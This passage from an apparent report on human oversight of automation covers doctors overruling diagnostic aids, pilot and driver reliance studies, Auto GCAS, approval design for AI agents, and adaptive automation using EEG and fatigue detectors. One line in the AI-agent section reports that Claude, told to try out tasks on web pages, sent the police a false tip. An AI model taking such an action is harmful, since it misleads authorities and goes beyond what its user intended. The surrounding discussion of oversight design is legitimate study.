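If the doctor always chose correctly when to use the aid, he would beat it by 3.5 percentage points. But if he spots only 60 per cent of the hard cases, he loses two-fifths of that benefit, and a moderate number of mistaken refusals to use the aid would eliminate the rest.

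Of 1,000 cases, 100 are hard. The doctor refuses the aid's answer in 60 of the hard cases and gets 21 more right than the aid would have. If he also refuses it in 90 ordinary cases, he gets about 14 fewer of those right, which still leaves him about 7 better off than if he had accepted every answer. If he refuses it in 180 ordinary cases, he gets 27 fewer right, which leaves him 6 worse off.

With these figures, the doctor has to be almost four times as likely to refuse the aid in a hard case as in an ordinary one. Besides being a good doctor, he has to be good at telling which cases are hard for the aid, and these may not be the ones he finds hard himself.

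The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If mistakes in hard cases did three times as much harm, the doctor would need to be only about 1.3 times as likely to refuse the aid there, and even the careless doctor in the table would be worth listening to. But if a new version of the aid got 60 per cent of hard cases right, he would need to be nine times as likely to refuse it there. As an aid improves, operators need to be more selective about overruling it. Once it does at least as well as the doctor in every kind of case he can recognise, he can no longer improve the result by choosing between the two answers.

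A hospital can check whether its doctors choose well by taking the cases in which they refused the aid and comparing both answers with the eventual diagnosis. It does not need to know which cases are hard. The doctor who refused the aid in 150 cases would have been right in 117 of them, compared with about 110 for the aid. The doctor who refused it in 240 cases would have been right in 189, compared with 195 for the aid. The hospital would have to save the rejected answers, but it could then use this evidence to decide how much freedom doctors should have to refuse the aid.

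### How people actually choose

In 1992 Lee and Moray studied how operators' trust and choice of control changed when a system developed faults. They suggested that operators choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the automatic controllers against their confidence in their ability to do the job manually.

This explains why two people with the same opinion of a machine may use it differently. Operators therefore need an accurate picture of their own ability as well as the machine's. If the doctor knew that the aid was right 95 per cent of the time in ordinary cases but believed that he was right 98 per cent of the time, he would refuse it far too often. A confidence display would not correct this, but a record of his own past diagnoses might.

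Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether pilots' stated trust predicts what they do. In their US Army experiment, 17 military aviators handled four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, communicating and monitoring systems. The aviators could switch on automation for any task, and a prompt suggested it when their performance fell below a threshold. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

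Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this system. Those with a greater tendency to trust automation also reported more trust in the system, but neither measure predicted how much they used it.

The task was a better guide to when aviators switched on the automation themselves. They did so in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. Managing resources and tracking needed continual attention, so it made sense to hand them over. Workload predicted whether the aviators accepted a prompt, with average ratings of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not.

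The automation's reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. Their use of the less reliable version may have been sensible rather than misuse, because an aviator with four things to do might handle a neglected task less well than an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. The aviators may also have had too little time to notice the difference. Those who used the automation more scored higher, by about one point for each 10 per cent increase in use, but did not report a lower workload.

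The experiment had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. It still gives good reason not to treat a questionnaire as evidence that operators will use a system properly.

Trust had a larger role in a driving experiment by Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), described in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Sixteen people drove a simulated car that could steer and control its speed. They could switch the automation on or off as they passed through construction zones, and when they stopped at junctions they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. Jeevanandam and Jain then fitted a separate model to each driver. They assumed that a driver would use the automation if trust was high enough, perceived risk was low enough or workload was high enough, with thresholds that differed from driver to driver.

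In most of the models, trust, perceived risk or both determined when the driver used the automation. Workload mattered for only one driver, probably because the drivers had no second task to keep them busy. The models fitted several drivers well, but Jeevanandam and Jain checked each model on the same drive they used to build it, so some of the fit may be due to chance.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. A driver may use automation more when her own trust rises, even if people who report high trust use it no more than others. Busy aviators may also have had less opportunity to act on their trust than drivers with one task.

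Drivers seem to take some account of the situation when deciding whether to use automation. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, let 29 people use cruise control as they wished on six simulated drives. They used it less of the time in more complex traffic. Doing mental arithmetic had no significant effect on their use, so they apparently responded more to the traffic than to their own mental workload.

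Leaving the cruise control off in heavy traffic would be a good choice if it was less reliable there. But drivers may have left it off simply because they could not stop it quickly, which is also a good reason. In the simulator, pressing the brake pedal neither slowed the car nor switched off the cruise control, so drivers had to use a button on the steering wheel.

These studies mostly suggest that people respond to the task in front of them, but they do not show that people can recognise when a machine is likely to be wrong, as the doctor in the example needed to. Tired operators may make even worse choices about when to use the automation.

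### When there are only seconds to decide

Inagaki's main example of a decision that a person should not always make is whether to abort a takeoff when an engine fails. Before each takeoff, the crew work out a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should brake and stay on the runway. If the aircraft has already reached V1, the pilot should take off and return for an emergency landing.

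The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to brake. An aircraft at 140 knots covers about 140 metres of runway in two seconds. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can cause similar symptoms.

Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this decision. It includes false alerts, pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate, and the losses from a wrong or late decision. He then compared the expected losses after an alert if the pilot decides with those if the computer decides. He found that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. When it is almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot may hesitate because he cannot tell whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

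This is a mathematical proof about a model, so it applies to real takeoffs only as far as the model's assumptions do. Designers could also try to make pilots less likely to hesitate. When an "Engine failure" message appears, the pilot has to work out whether to stop, if the aircraft is below V1, or go, if it is above. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" as well. In an experiment by Inagaki and two colleagues, however, decisions were less accurate with this display than when authority was transferred between pilot and computer. The display also changes the pilot's role, because the computer has already made the decision when it shows "Abort", and the pilot only has to carry it out or refuse.

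Refusing to follow automated advice can be dangerous when other people are relying on the same system. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with collision-avoidance systems were converging over southern Germany. The systems coordinated their advice so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. The crew advised to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the other crew descended as advised, and the aircraft collided. Even a crew that is sure its advice is wrong can see only part of a plan that involves both aircraft.

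### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best evidence for letting a machine act without consent comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the fighter system Inagaki used as an example of level 6. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the system's developers, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when pilots lose track of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target or pass out during a tight turn.

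Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

A student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and his F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS began to recover the aircraft, and the pilot woke up in time to help. A warning or a request for approval would have been useless to him. An Air Force article, Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, also describes a trainee who survived a loss of consciousness because the system acted.

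Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives totals of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because its count is earlier. Neither count appears to be recent.

Saves can be hard to identify because a conscious pilot might have pulled up anyway. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counted three incidents, from 2016, 2020 and 2021, as saves. Lockheed Martin considered only the 2020 incident a definite save, although it had more reason to claim all three. The number of saves also doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. Still, a few cases like that of the unconscious student are enough to show that a rule requiring the pilot's consent every time would lead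 to deaths.

Armed forces are extending this kind of protection to more aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on two more types of aircraft. In December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin would supply Israel with a system that can take control of an F-16 to prevent a crash.

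### Narrow, predictable and known to the pilot

A supporter of human-centred automation can accept this evidence and still object to giving machines general authority over pilots. Auto GCAS has authority over one manoeuvre for a few seconds, and the pilot remains in command for the rest of the flight. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.

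A system that pulls the aircraft up only at the last moment gives pilots as much time as possible to recover by themselves, and acts only when they probably won't. If it pulled up ten seconds earlier, it would interfere with many pilots who were flying low on purpose, and some would soon want to switch it off.

The system is also fairly predictable, because it always responds to the same danger with the same kind of manoeuvre. Pilots know that it exists and can override it. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also had a narrow purpose, but the Lion Air crew did not know about it.

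Narrow authority can still be dangerous if the system acts on bad information. The device that feathered the wrong propeller on the Nord 262 had only one function, and a broken hose was enough to trigger it. Designers should therefore ask what a false activation would do. A fighter pilot usually loses some speed and perhaps a target in an unnecessary pull-up, although it could be serious if another aircraft was just above. Feathering a healthy engine just after takeoff removes half the power of a twin-engined aircraft, so automatic feathering should require much better evidence than an automatic pull-up.

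To reconcile automatic action with the operator's command, Inagaki argues that a machine may take a life-saving action without an instruction at the time if the operator approved such actions beforehand. A pilot can then make the decision on the ground, with time to learn what the system does and when. This is sensible, but the pilot's approval means little if the air force requires the system on every flight. The air force has then made the choice and only told the pilot about it, although that is still much better than not telling the pilot.

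How much authority the automation should have also depends on the operators' training and the time they have to respond. Inagaki notes that newer ground-proximity systems give airline pilots an urgent warning about 20 to 30 seconds before a possible crash. A driver may get only a few seconds' warning of a collision, and private drivers have far less training than airline pilots. Automatic emergency braking in a car is therefore easier to justify than an automatic pull-up in an airliner, even though the principle is the same.

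### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent that handles letters or software rarely has to act within two seconds, so it can usually ask its user first. The difficulty is the number of requests. At Claude's usual rate in the coding sessions that Anthropic studied, a user who had to approve every action would get about 40 requests per session, which would take almost seven minutes to answer at ten seconds each.

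The loss of attention is probably worse than the loss of time. If one action in 400 would do harm, the user would be asked to approve, on average, 399 harmless actions for every harmful one, over about ten sessions. Each time she clicks "yes" without reading and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to do it again. Bainbridge saw the same problem in people who watch for rare faults, although here the user also has to approve each action.

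Being busy may make the problem worse. The Army aviators accepted more prompts when their workload was higher. Those prompts were offers to take over a task, whereas an AI agent asks its user to judge a particular action, so the result may not apply to AI agents. If it does, users will be more likely to approve an action when they are busy and have little attention to spare for it.

Approval requests that nobody reads can also obscure who is responsible. The record will show that a person approved the harmful action, even though she had no real chance of catching it. When a company adds prompts mainly to have such a record, it comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

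#### Asking less often

Suppose a user gets 40 requests per session and reads them so hastily that she catches only 30 per cent of the harmful actions. If the agent asks only about the four actions that seem most serious, she reads those requests properly and catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions among them. If those four include 70 per cent of all harmful actions, she catches 56 per cent overall. But if they include only 30 per cent, she catches 24 per cent, slightly fewer than if the agent had asked about everything.

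Making fewer requests for approval therefore helps only if the system can identify which actions are likely to matter. This is similar to the doctor's problem of spotting hard cases, but it is sometimes easier because the system can often judge an action by its effects. For example, an agent should request approval before deleting the only copy of a document, however confident it is.

The user can also approve a plan and leave the agent to carry it out. People in Anthropic's sessions already divided the work roughly this way. Approving a plan takes little time and gives the user a reason to think about her goal. However, a plan that sounds safe can include a harmful step. "Try out tasks on these web pages" led Claude to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. The user should therefore also approve any step that has serious effects outside the plan.

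#### Combining the four decisions

The user whose agent handles her letters could control each kind of action differently. She might switch the agent on for orders and invoices but handle disputes herself. She could give it standing permission to pay known suppliers up to £100, the sort of advance approval Inagaki recommends. She would have to approve each larger payment individually.

For routine replies, a veto may be enough. The agent could show the operator each draft and send it after ten minutes unless she objects. But if she is in a meeting, she will not see the draft in time, so the agent cannot treat her silence as agreement. A veto is therefore suitable only for letters that she would be content to send unread.

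The system should block some actions without asking the user to decide, such as sending her passwords to another website. Letting a system automatically block an agent's action is often easier to justify than letting it automatically take one. If the system blocks a letter by mistake, the user can usually send it later. Doing nothing is not as safe when an aircraft is close to the ground.

Finally, she should be able to stop the agent at any time without relying on its cooperation. Even a reliable stop button can leave work half done. If the agent was moving customer records, for example, some may be in the old system, some in the new one and some in both. The designers should divide such work into small steps that the software can finish or undo, and the screen should show her which steps are complete. Otherwise she may hesitate to use the button for fear of making things worse.

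## How can a system tell that its operator is overloaded or tired?

An operator who can approve, veto or stop the automation may not notice that she should if she is overloaded or half asleep. Adaptive automation is meant to help by changing how much the machine does in response to the operator's state or the situation. To do this well, the machine has to estimate the operator's workload and fatigue, which it cannot observe directly.

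### The adaptive loop

An adaptive automation system takes measurements, such as how long an air traffic controller takes to accept each new aircraft, and uses them to estimate how overloaded or tired the controller is. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system reassigns tasks, for example by taking over routine transfers of aircraft to the next sector. It then measures again, and the new measurements partly reflect that change.

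In *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe the aim of adaptive automation as providing the right amount of automation at all times, with more when workload is high and less when it is low. A system can't measure workload directly, so it has to infer it. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* points out that workload can rise because the task has become more demanding or because the person's capacity has fallen. One measurement often can't distinguish the two, and most researchers doubt that any single measure of workload is good enough.

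### Five kinds of trigger

The trigger is the measurement or event that makes the system change. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, lists five kinds of trigger, and researchers still use that list.

| Trigger | What it detects | When it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Mission event | A situation that usually brings more work | At once, or beforehand if the event is planned |
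| Operator's performance | Errors, slow responses and missed tasks | After performance has fallen |
| Body and brain signals | Changes in effort or alertness | Within seconds or minutes, perhaps before performance falls |
| Model of the operator and task | Overload that the model predicts | Before the overload, if the model is right |
| Combination | Whatever its parts detect | Depends on how the system combines them |

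Mission events are the simplest signal to use. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of Aegis, a combat system for warships, whose rules the commander sets before a battle. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft comes within a set range, but the operator must press a button to fire it. In another, the system defends the ship without waiting for human approval. Such rules are easy to understand and can take effect immediately, but they don't depend on the operator's condition, so they provide help even when the operator is coping well and provide none to an exhausted operator if no triggering event occurs.

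A system can also monitor the operator's performance, which is closer to what designers care about. But the researcher Mark Scerbo, quoted by Prinzel, said that such a system would be "entirely reactive". Operators can also hide strain for a while by trying harder, so their performance may look normal until shortly before it collapses. And operators who supervise automation often do little that a computer could score. A pilot in cruise, for example, may touch nothing for several minutes.

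The user of an AI agent provides more evidence. If she used to spend ten seconds on each approval and now spends one, the agent could suggest that she take a break. But she may be faster because the requests have become easier.

*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* tested a way to detect problems earlier in a simplified air traffic control task. The system monitored for decisions that would make the controller's work harder later, and offered solutions once the controller had made too many of them. More of this support made participants more frustrated and did not improve their workload ratings. Such a system may flag a decision as a mistake when it is the first step of a plan that the system has no information about.

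Body and brain signals are available continuously, even when the operator is only watching. A useful signal has to be sensitive enough to register moment-to-moment changes. Parasuraman and colleagues also want it to be diagnostic, meaning that it shows which part of the operator's capacity is under strain. A pilot who cannot take in another display may still have plenty of attention for a spoken message, so a system that detects only high workload could easily take away the wrong task.

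A model can predict overload without measuring the operator. Suppose the model allows 20 seconds of the controller's attention for each aircraft every two minutes. Seven aircraft then need 140 seconds of attention in 120 seconds, and the system can predict the overload before the seventh arrives. But a very good controller may need only 15 seconds for each aircraft, or 105 seconds in total, and the system will then give her help that she does not want.

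Combining triggers can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021), for example, classifies workload from physiological and behavioural data together. A system that acts only when both traffic is heavy and the controller is slow will raise fewer false alarms than one that acts on either sign, but it will miss more cases and usually act later.

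### The engagement index

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes the best-known brain-signal method. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the system uses this recording to decide whether a person or a computer should do a task.

Only six people took part in that study, so Frederick Freeman, a psychologist at Old Dominion University, repeated it with 36 students. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, describes the procedure in detail. The students used a joystick for a tracking task, which means correcting the drift of a moving target, and the computer could take the task over. The system worked as follows:

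1. Four electrodes, at the top and towards the back of the head, recorded the EEG.
2. The computer calculated the power of the signal in three frequency bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta tends to increase when people are alert, and alpha and theta tend to increase when they are not.
3. It divided beta power by the sum of alpha and theta power to get the engagement index. If beta makes up 20 per cent of the total, alpha 30 and theta 50, the index is 20/80, or 0.25.
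4. It averaged the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds.
5. If the index was falling, the student had to do the tracking. If it was rising, the computer did it.

The last step is negative feedback, because the system counteracts whatever change it detects. A student who is becoming less engaged gets something to do, and one who is becoming more engaged gets a rest. The researchers also ran the system with positive feedback, which gave the tracking task to students whose index was already rising.

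Comparing negative and positive feedback was a clever way to choose an index. If doing the task by hand makes people more engaged, and the index measures engagement, negative feedback should keep reversing the trend, so control should switch often between person and machine. Positive feedback should reinforce the trend and produce longer periods of each kind of control. An index unrelated to the task would behave much the same under both. Pope and colleagues tried four indices, and beta/(alpha + theta) followed the expected pattern best. Freeman got the same result when comparing it with two simpler indices, beta/alpha and 1/alpha, which showed no consistent pattern. The difference lasted through three 16-minute trials.

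This is good evidence that the index responds to whether the person is doing the task. It is weaker evidence that the index measures engagement, because a signal that only detected the effort of moving a joystick might pass the same test. It also provides little evidence about tasks that involve more thinking and less movement.

Another drawback of using the slope of the index is that it ignores the level. A student whose index slips from 0.50 to 0.45 gets more work, while one whose index climbs from 0.15 to 0.20 gets less, although the second is much less engaged. Freeman found that negative feedback did not hold beta and theta activity as steady as expected, and thought the slope rule might be partly responsible.

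Later versions compared each person's index with their own normal level. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues recorded each participant's average index during 20 minutes of practice, shortened the averaging window to 20 seconds and discarded stretches of signal with suspiciously high voltages. Researchers are still interested in using the method for training, and *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) describes a flight trainer that adapts to the user's brain signals.

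### Why one threshold is not enough

Frequent switching was a sign in the laboratory that the index worked, but it would be a serious nuisance in a cockpit. Suppose a system rates workload from 0 to 100, updates the rating every two seconds and takes over a task whenever the rating is above 60. If the rating wavers between 58 and 62, the task could change hands 30 times a minute, and a pilot could soon lose track of whether the system is flying. O'Hara and Higgins warn that physiological measures are especially likely to cause such rapid switching because they can rise and fall quickly.

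Engineers usually solve the problem with two thresholds, an arrangement called hysteresis. The system might take the task over at 70 and give it back only when the rating drops to 50. Small fluctuations around either number then don't switch the task back and forth.

The gap between the upper and lower thresholds has to be larger than the drop in workload that the automation itself causes. Suppose a task adds 15 points to the operator's workload rating. When the rating reaches 70, the system takes over the task and the rating falls to 55. If the lower threshold is 60, the system immediately gives the task back, the rating returns to 70 and the cycle repeats, even though the measurements are accurate. If the lower threshold is 50, the system keeps the task until the operator's other work becomes easier.

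A designer can also make the system wait before it reacts, or keep each setting for a minimum time. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, the computer took over the tracking task for an average of ten seconds at a time. Such short turns may be acceptable for following a target on a screen, but a pilot could hardly hand over a landing and take it back ten seconds later.

All these methods, even averaging, make the system slower to respond. If an operator's state changes suddenly, a 40-second average takes 20 seconds to reflect half of the change. The Boeing 767 that descended too steeply towards Boston was about 17 seconds from the ground when its crew broke off the landing. Averaged brain signals are therefore better suited to changes that last for minutes than to sudden emergencies. In an emergency, a mission event such as a terrain warning is a much faster trigger.

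### Overloaded, worn out or bored

A system that detects a struggling operator still has to determine what kind of help to give. Workload depends on the current tasks and can change within seconds. Fatigue is a loss of capacity that may continue after the work becomes easy.

Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues' *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) distinguishes two forms of fatigue caused by the work itself. Active fatigue follows long periods of demanding effort, such as handling heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from long, monotonous monitoring with too little to do. The paper cites an earlier study in which drivers reported lower workload but more fatigue when supervising trains that accelerated and braked automatically than they did under an even higher grade of automation. Driving simulator experiments have also linked passive fatigue to wandering thoughts, slower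 responses to hazards and a higher risk of collision.

Active and passive fatigue need conflicting remedies. A controller with active fatigue probably needs less to do and, before long, a break. A train driver with passive fatigue may get worse if the system takes away his last task. Yet both may react slowly and have a low engagement index. An adaptive system that responds to every slow reaction by automating more would help the controller and harm the driver. The system that Pope and his colleagues built instead gives people work when their engagement falls, which is sensible for someone who is bored but not for someone at the end of ten hard hours.

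If a driver is sleepy from lack of sleep, a task may keep him awake for a few more minutes, but only sleep will restore his alertness, so the system should try to get him off the road.

The operator's recent work can help to separate these cases. A slow response after three hours of watching an empty track suggests passive fatigue, while the same response after three hours of disruption suggests active fatigue. A system with a clock and a traffic record may therefore distinguish states that it could not tell apart from the operator's body alone. It usually has time to collect this evidence because mental fatigue builds up gradually, although drowsiness can come and go within seconds.

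### Fatigue on real trains and in cars

Railways have long tried to check that drivers are alert. The traditional device is a pedal or handle that the driver must operate regularly to keep the train moving. It can detect a driver who has collapsed, but drivers learn to operate it so automatically that they can keep doing so while paying little attention to the track.

Bosch and colleagues tested many modern sensors on professional drivers, 14 in a simulator and another six on a railway line in Saxony. Each driver drove for 15 minutes, did a tiring memory task for an hour, then drove for another 15 minutes. On a nine-point scale of sleepiness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the railway.

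In both places, the drivers breathed more slowly and their heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats) increased, as expected. Brain activity, skin conductance and blink duration showed no clear pattern of fatigue. The drivers spotted objects beside the track faster on the second drive, probably because they had practised.

None of the statistical tests was significant, so the results for breathing and heart rate are promising but preliminary. The study also had no comparison group that rested instead of doing the memory task, so some of the change may have come from sitting still for an hour or getting used to the equipment. And a memory task mainly produces active fatigue, whereas drivers of highly automated trains are more likely to suffer from passive fatigue.

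Vibration also interrupted the sensors' cables, and running several wireless sensors at once overloaded the connection. On the real railway, the data on blinking were usable for only three of the six drivers. Cameras in a driver's cab have further problems, such as glare from the sun and sudden changes of light at tunnels.

Many new cars monitor their drivers for drowsiness. Some systems detect unusual steering, while others use a camera to track the driver's eyelids, gaze and head. Bosch and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from real roads. In a study of severely sleep-deprived drivers, long eyelid closures and other blink measures matched actual failures, such as leaving the lane or having to end the drive early.

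However, severe lack of sleep is probably the easiest case to detect. A bored driver can be thinking about something else with his eyes wide open, and the train drivers' blinks did not get longer even though they felt sleepier. Camera footage of a driver is therefore better evidence that he is falling asleep than that he is ready to take over from the automation. People also differ in how they blink and how their hearts respond, which is a reason to adjust the system to each driver. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) takes this personalised approach in real automated driving.

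### Why most alarms may be false

Fatigue detectors, like warnings of rare dangers in flight, can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose operators are impaired 2 per cent of the time, and a detector catches 90 per cent of impaired operators (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 per cent of fit ones (its specificity). About 73 per cent of its alarms would then be false.

Suppose operators are impaired in 200 of 10,000 checks, and a detector catches 180 of these cases. If it also raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the 9,800 checks on fit operators, it will produce 490 false alarms. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, or about 27 per cent, will be correct. At the same false alarm rate, checking an operator once a minute through an eight-hour shift would produce about 24 false alarms.

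| Change to the detector or its use | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Detects every impaired operator | 29% |
| Passes 99% of fit operators | 65% |
| Used when operators are impaired 20% of the time | 82% |

Detecting more of the impaired operators barely raises the proportion of alarms that are correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as does using the detector mainly when fatigue is common, such as late in a night shift. This is another reason to combine a body signal with information about the work.

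The system could also wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, about 87 per cent of these double alarms would be right, but the system would catch only 81 per cent of impaired operators. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A camera that mistakes a driver's naturally narrow eyes for sleepiness will probably do so again a minute later.

Whether 27 per cent is good enough depends on how the system responds to a detection. A light that suggests a rest is a minor inconvenience to a fit driver and could save a sleepy one. Taking control away from a fit driver could itself be dangerous. A designer could reasonably use the same detector to turn on the light but not to take control.

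### Do workload and fatigue predict a bad takeover?

Detecting fatigue is useful mainly if it shows who will have trouble when the automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* by asking people how they felt.

The 204 participants, all students, did a simulated air traffic control task in which they had to keep aircraft from coming too close together. For half the participants, the automation resolved these conflicts itself, while for the other half it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict. In both groups, the automation missed six of 30 conflicts, which the participants had to notice and resolve without help. The task paused every three minutes for them to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

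When participants rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. The odds were 1.4 times lower for a one-point rise in fatigue. Someone who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts would therefore resolve about 70 per cent after the rise in workload, or 74 per cent after the rise in fatigue. These differences are useful but too small for a system to predict that a particular takeover will fail.

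Comparing people's workload ratings with their own average worked better than comparing them with other people's ratings. Participants who generally reported a higher workload than others did not miss significantly more conflicts overall, perhaps because people use the rating scale differently. This supports using personal baselines. However, Griffiths and colleagues calculated each person's average from the whole session, including ratings given after the failure they were trying to predict. A real system could use only earlier ratings.

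The results have also been so unstable that a trigger based on the 2022 findings would have needed redesigning in 2025. In the 2022 study, Griffiths and her colleagues tested 102 students on the more automated version of the task. Workload did not predict how quickly they took over, while higher trust made them slower and greater fatigue made some of them faster. In the new study, the effects of trust and fatigue did not appear with the same version, and higher workload predicted more missed conflicts. With both versions combined, higher trust went with fewer missed conflicts.

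Even with the more automated version, people did worse when they felt busier than usual. This new finding counts against the idea that automation causes bad takeovers only by leaving people with too little to do. But the participants were not professional controllers, and nobody knows whether the same workload ratings would predict how well a professional takes over.

Asking operators how tired or overloaded they are is easy and avoids having to interpret heart-rate data. But it interrupts their work, and a controller handling real traffic cannot pause it to answer. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) points out that fatigue can build up without the operator noticing. It also describes a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base where even the researchers taking part had trouble regularly completing short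 reports on their own condition.

### Who sees the measurements?

Sensors avoid these problems by measuring people all the time, but this raises other concerns. A record of someone's heartbeat may reveal illness as well as fatigue, and a camera used to detect drooping eyelids also films everything else the driver does. Grzeszczuk and colleagues note that operators may fear their employer will use constant monitoring to evaluate them and dismiss some of them.

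Operators can distort the measurements if they fear the results will count against them. A controller may report less fatigue than she feels. She cannot control her heart rate as easily, but she can wear the sensor loosely or leave it at home. Grzeszczuk and his colleagues, one of whom has worked as a controller, recommend introducing monitoring systems gradually and openly, as a support for operators.

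Designers can also limit what the system keeps. A car can analyse the camera image on board, delete it within seconds and store only a record that it gave a warning. This protects the driver's privacy but makes it harder to investigate an accident or find out why the detector keeps making mistakes. An airline could keep more data for a short time and let only its safety staff see it.

An employer should not treat an alarm as proof that someone was unfit to work. With the detector in the example, a manager who disciplined a driver after every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

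## Does automation that adapts to its operator improve performance?

Adaptive automation is meant to keep the operator within a band of "proper" workload, as *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* puts it, because having too little to do can be as disastrous as having too much. If this works, operators should perform better in busy periods without losing track of the system in quiet ones, avoiding much of the trade-off that Wickens and his colleagues found with fixed automation.

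An experiment showing that adaptive automation helps busy operators may provide no evidence that it re-engages idle ones, and vice versa. For example, a system could help a controller handle heavy traffic and still leave her unable to notice when it fails.

### What to compare it with

Suppose a controller scores 60 out of 100 in busy periods and 90 in quiet ones, and her shift is half busy and half quiet. An aid adds 20 points when she is busy but only 2 when she is not.

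| When she has the aid | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 75 |
| Half the time, at random | 80.5 |
| In every busy period | 85 |
| Always | 86 |

The well-timed aid adds 10 points compared with no aid, of which 5.5 come from having help half the time and 4.5 from having it at the right moments. An experiment that compares adaptive help only with unaided work can't separate these two effects. Researchers also need a group that gets the same amount of help at random or fixed times. In the strictest version, called yoking, each person in the control group gets exactly the schedule that the system produced for somebody else.

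The controller scores highest with constant help because a working aid does no harm in quiet periods. On these figures, adapting the help to her is only worthwhile if constant help has some other drawback, such as making her slower to notice when the aid is wrong. Experiments therefore also have to include automation failures, to test whether it does.

### Ten minutes of manual work

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether handing work back to people helps them catch automation failures. In three 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while the automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants were supposed to catch.

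In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engine by hand for ten minutes. Participants in a second group had to do this only if they had been catching too few failures. The control groups kept the automation throughout. Everyone was poor at catching failures for the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than the control groups.

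*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, includes the same team's figures for an experiment with this design. In the ten minutes after the manual spell, participants caught about 60 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the control group. The difference then shrank over the remaining blocks, so operators would probably need regular manual spells.

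The benefit appeared too quickly to come from preserving skill. Working manually may have reminded participants what malfunctions look like and how often they occur, much as the Berlin participants became more careful after an aid missed faults during training.

It is less clear that the automation needed to adapt. A manual spell at a fixed time worked, and the researchers found no evidence that the benefit depended on what triggered the spell. But this was a weak test of the trigger. Participants in the triggered group got the spell if they had caught fewer than 57 per cent of the failures, and people supervising this automation typically caught only about 32 per cent. Most of that group therefore probably got the same ten minutes of manual work at the same time as the fixed group. The experiments are good evidence for regular manual work, but an employer could schedule that without adaptive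 automation.

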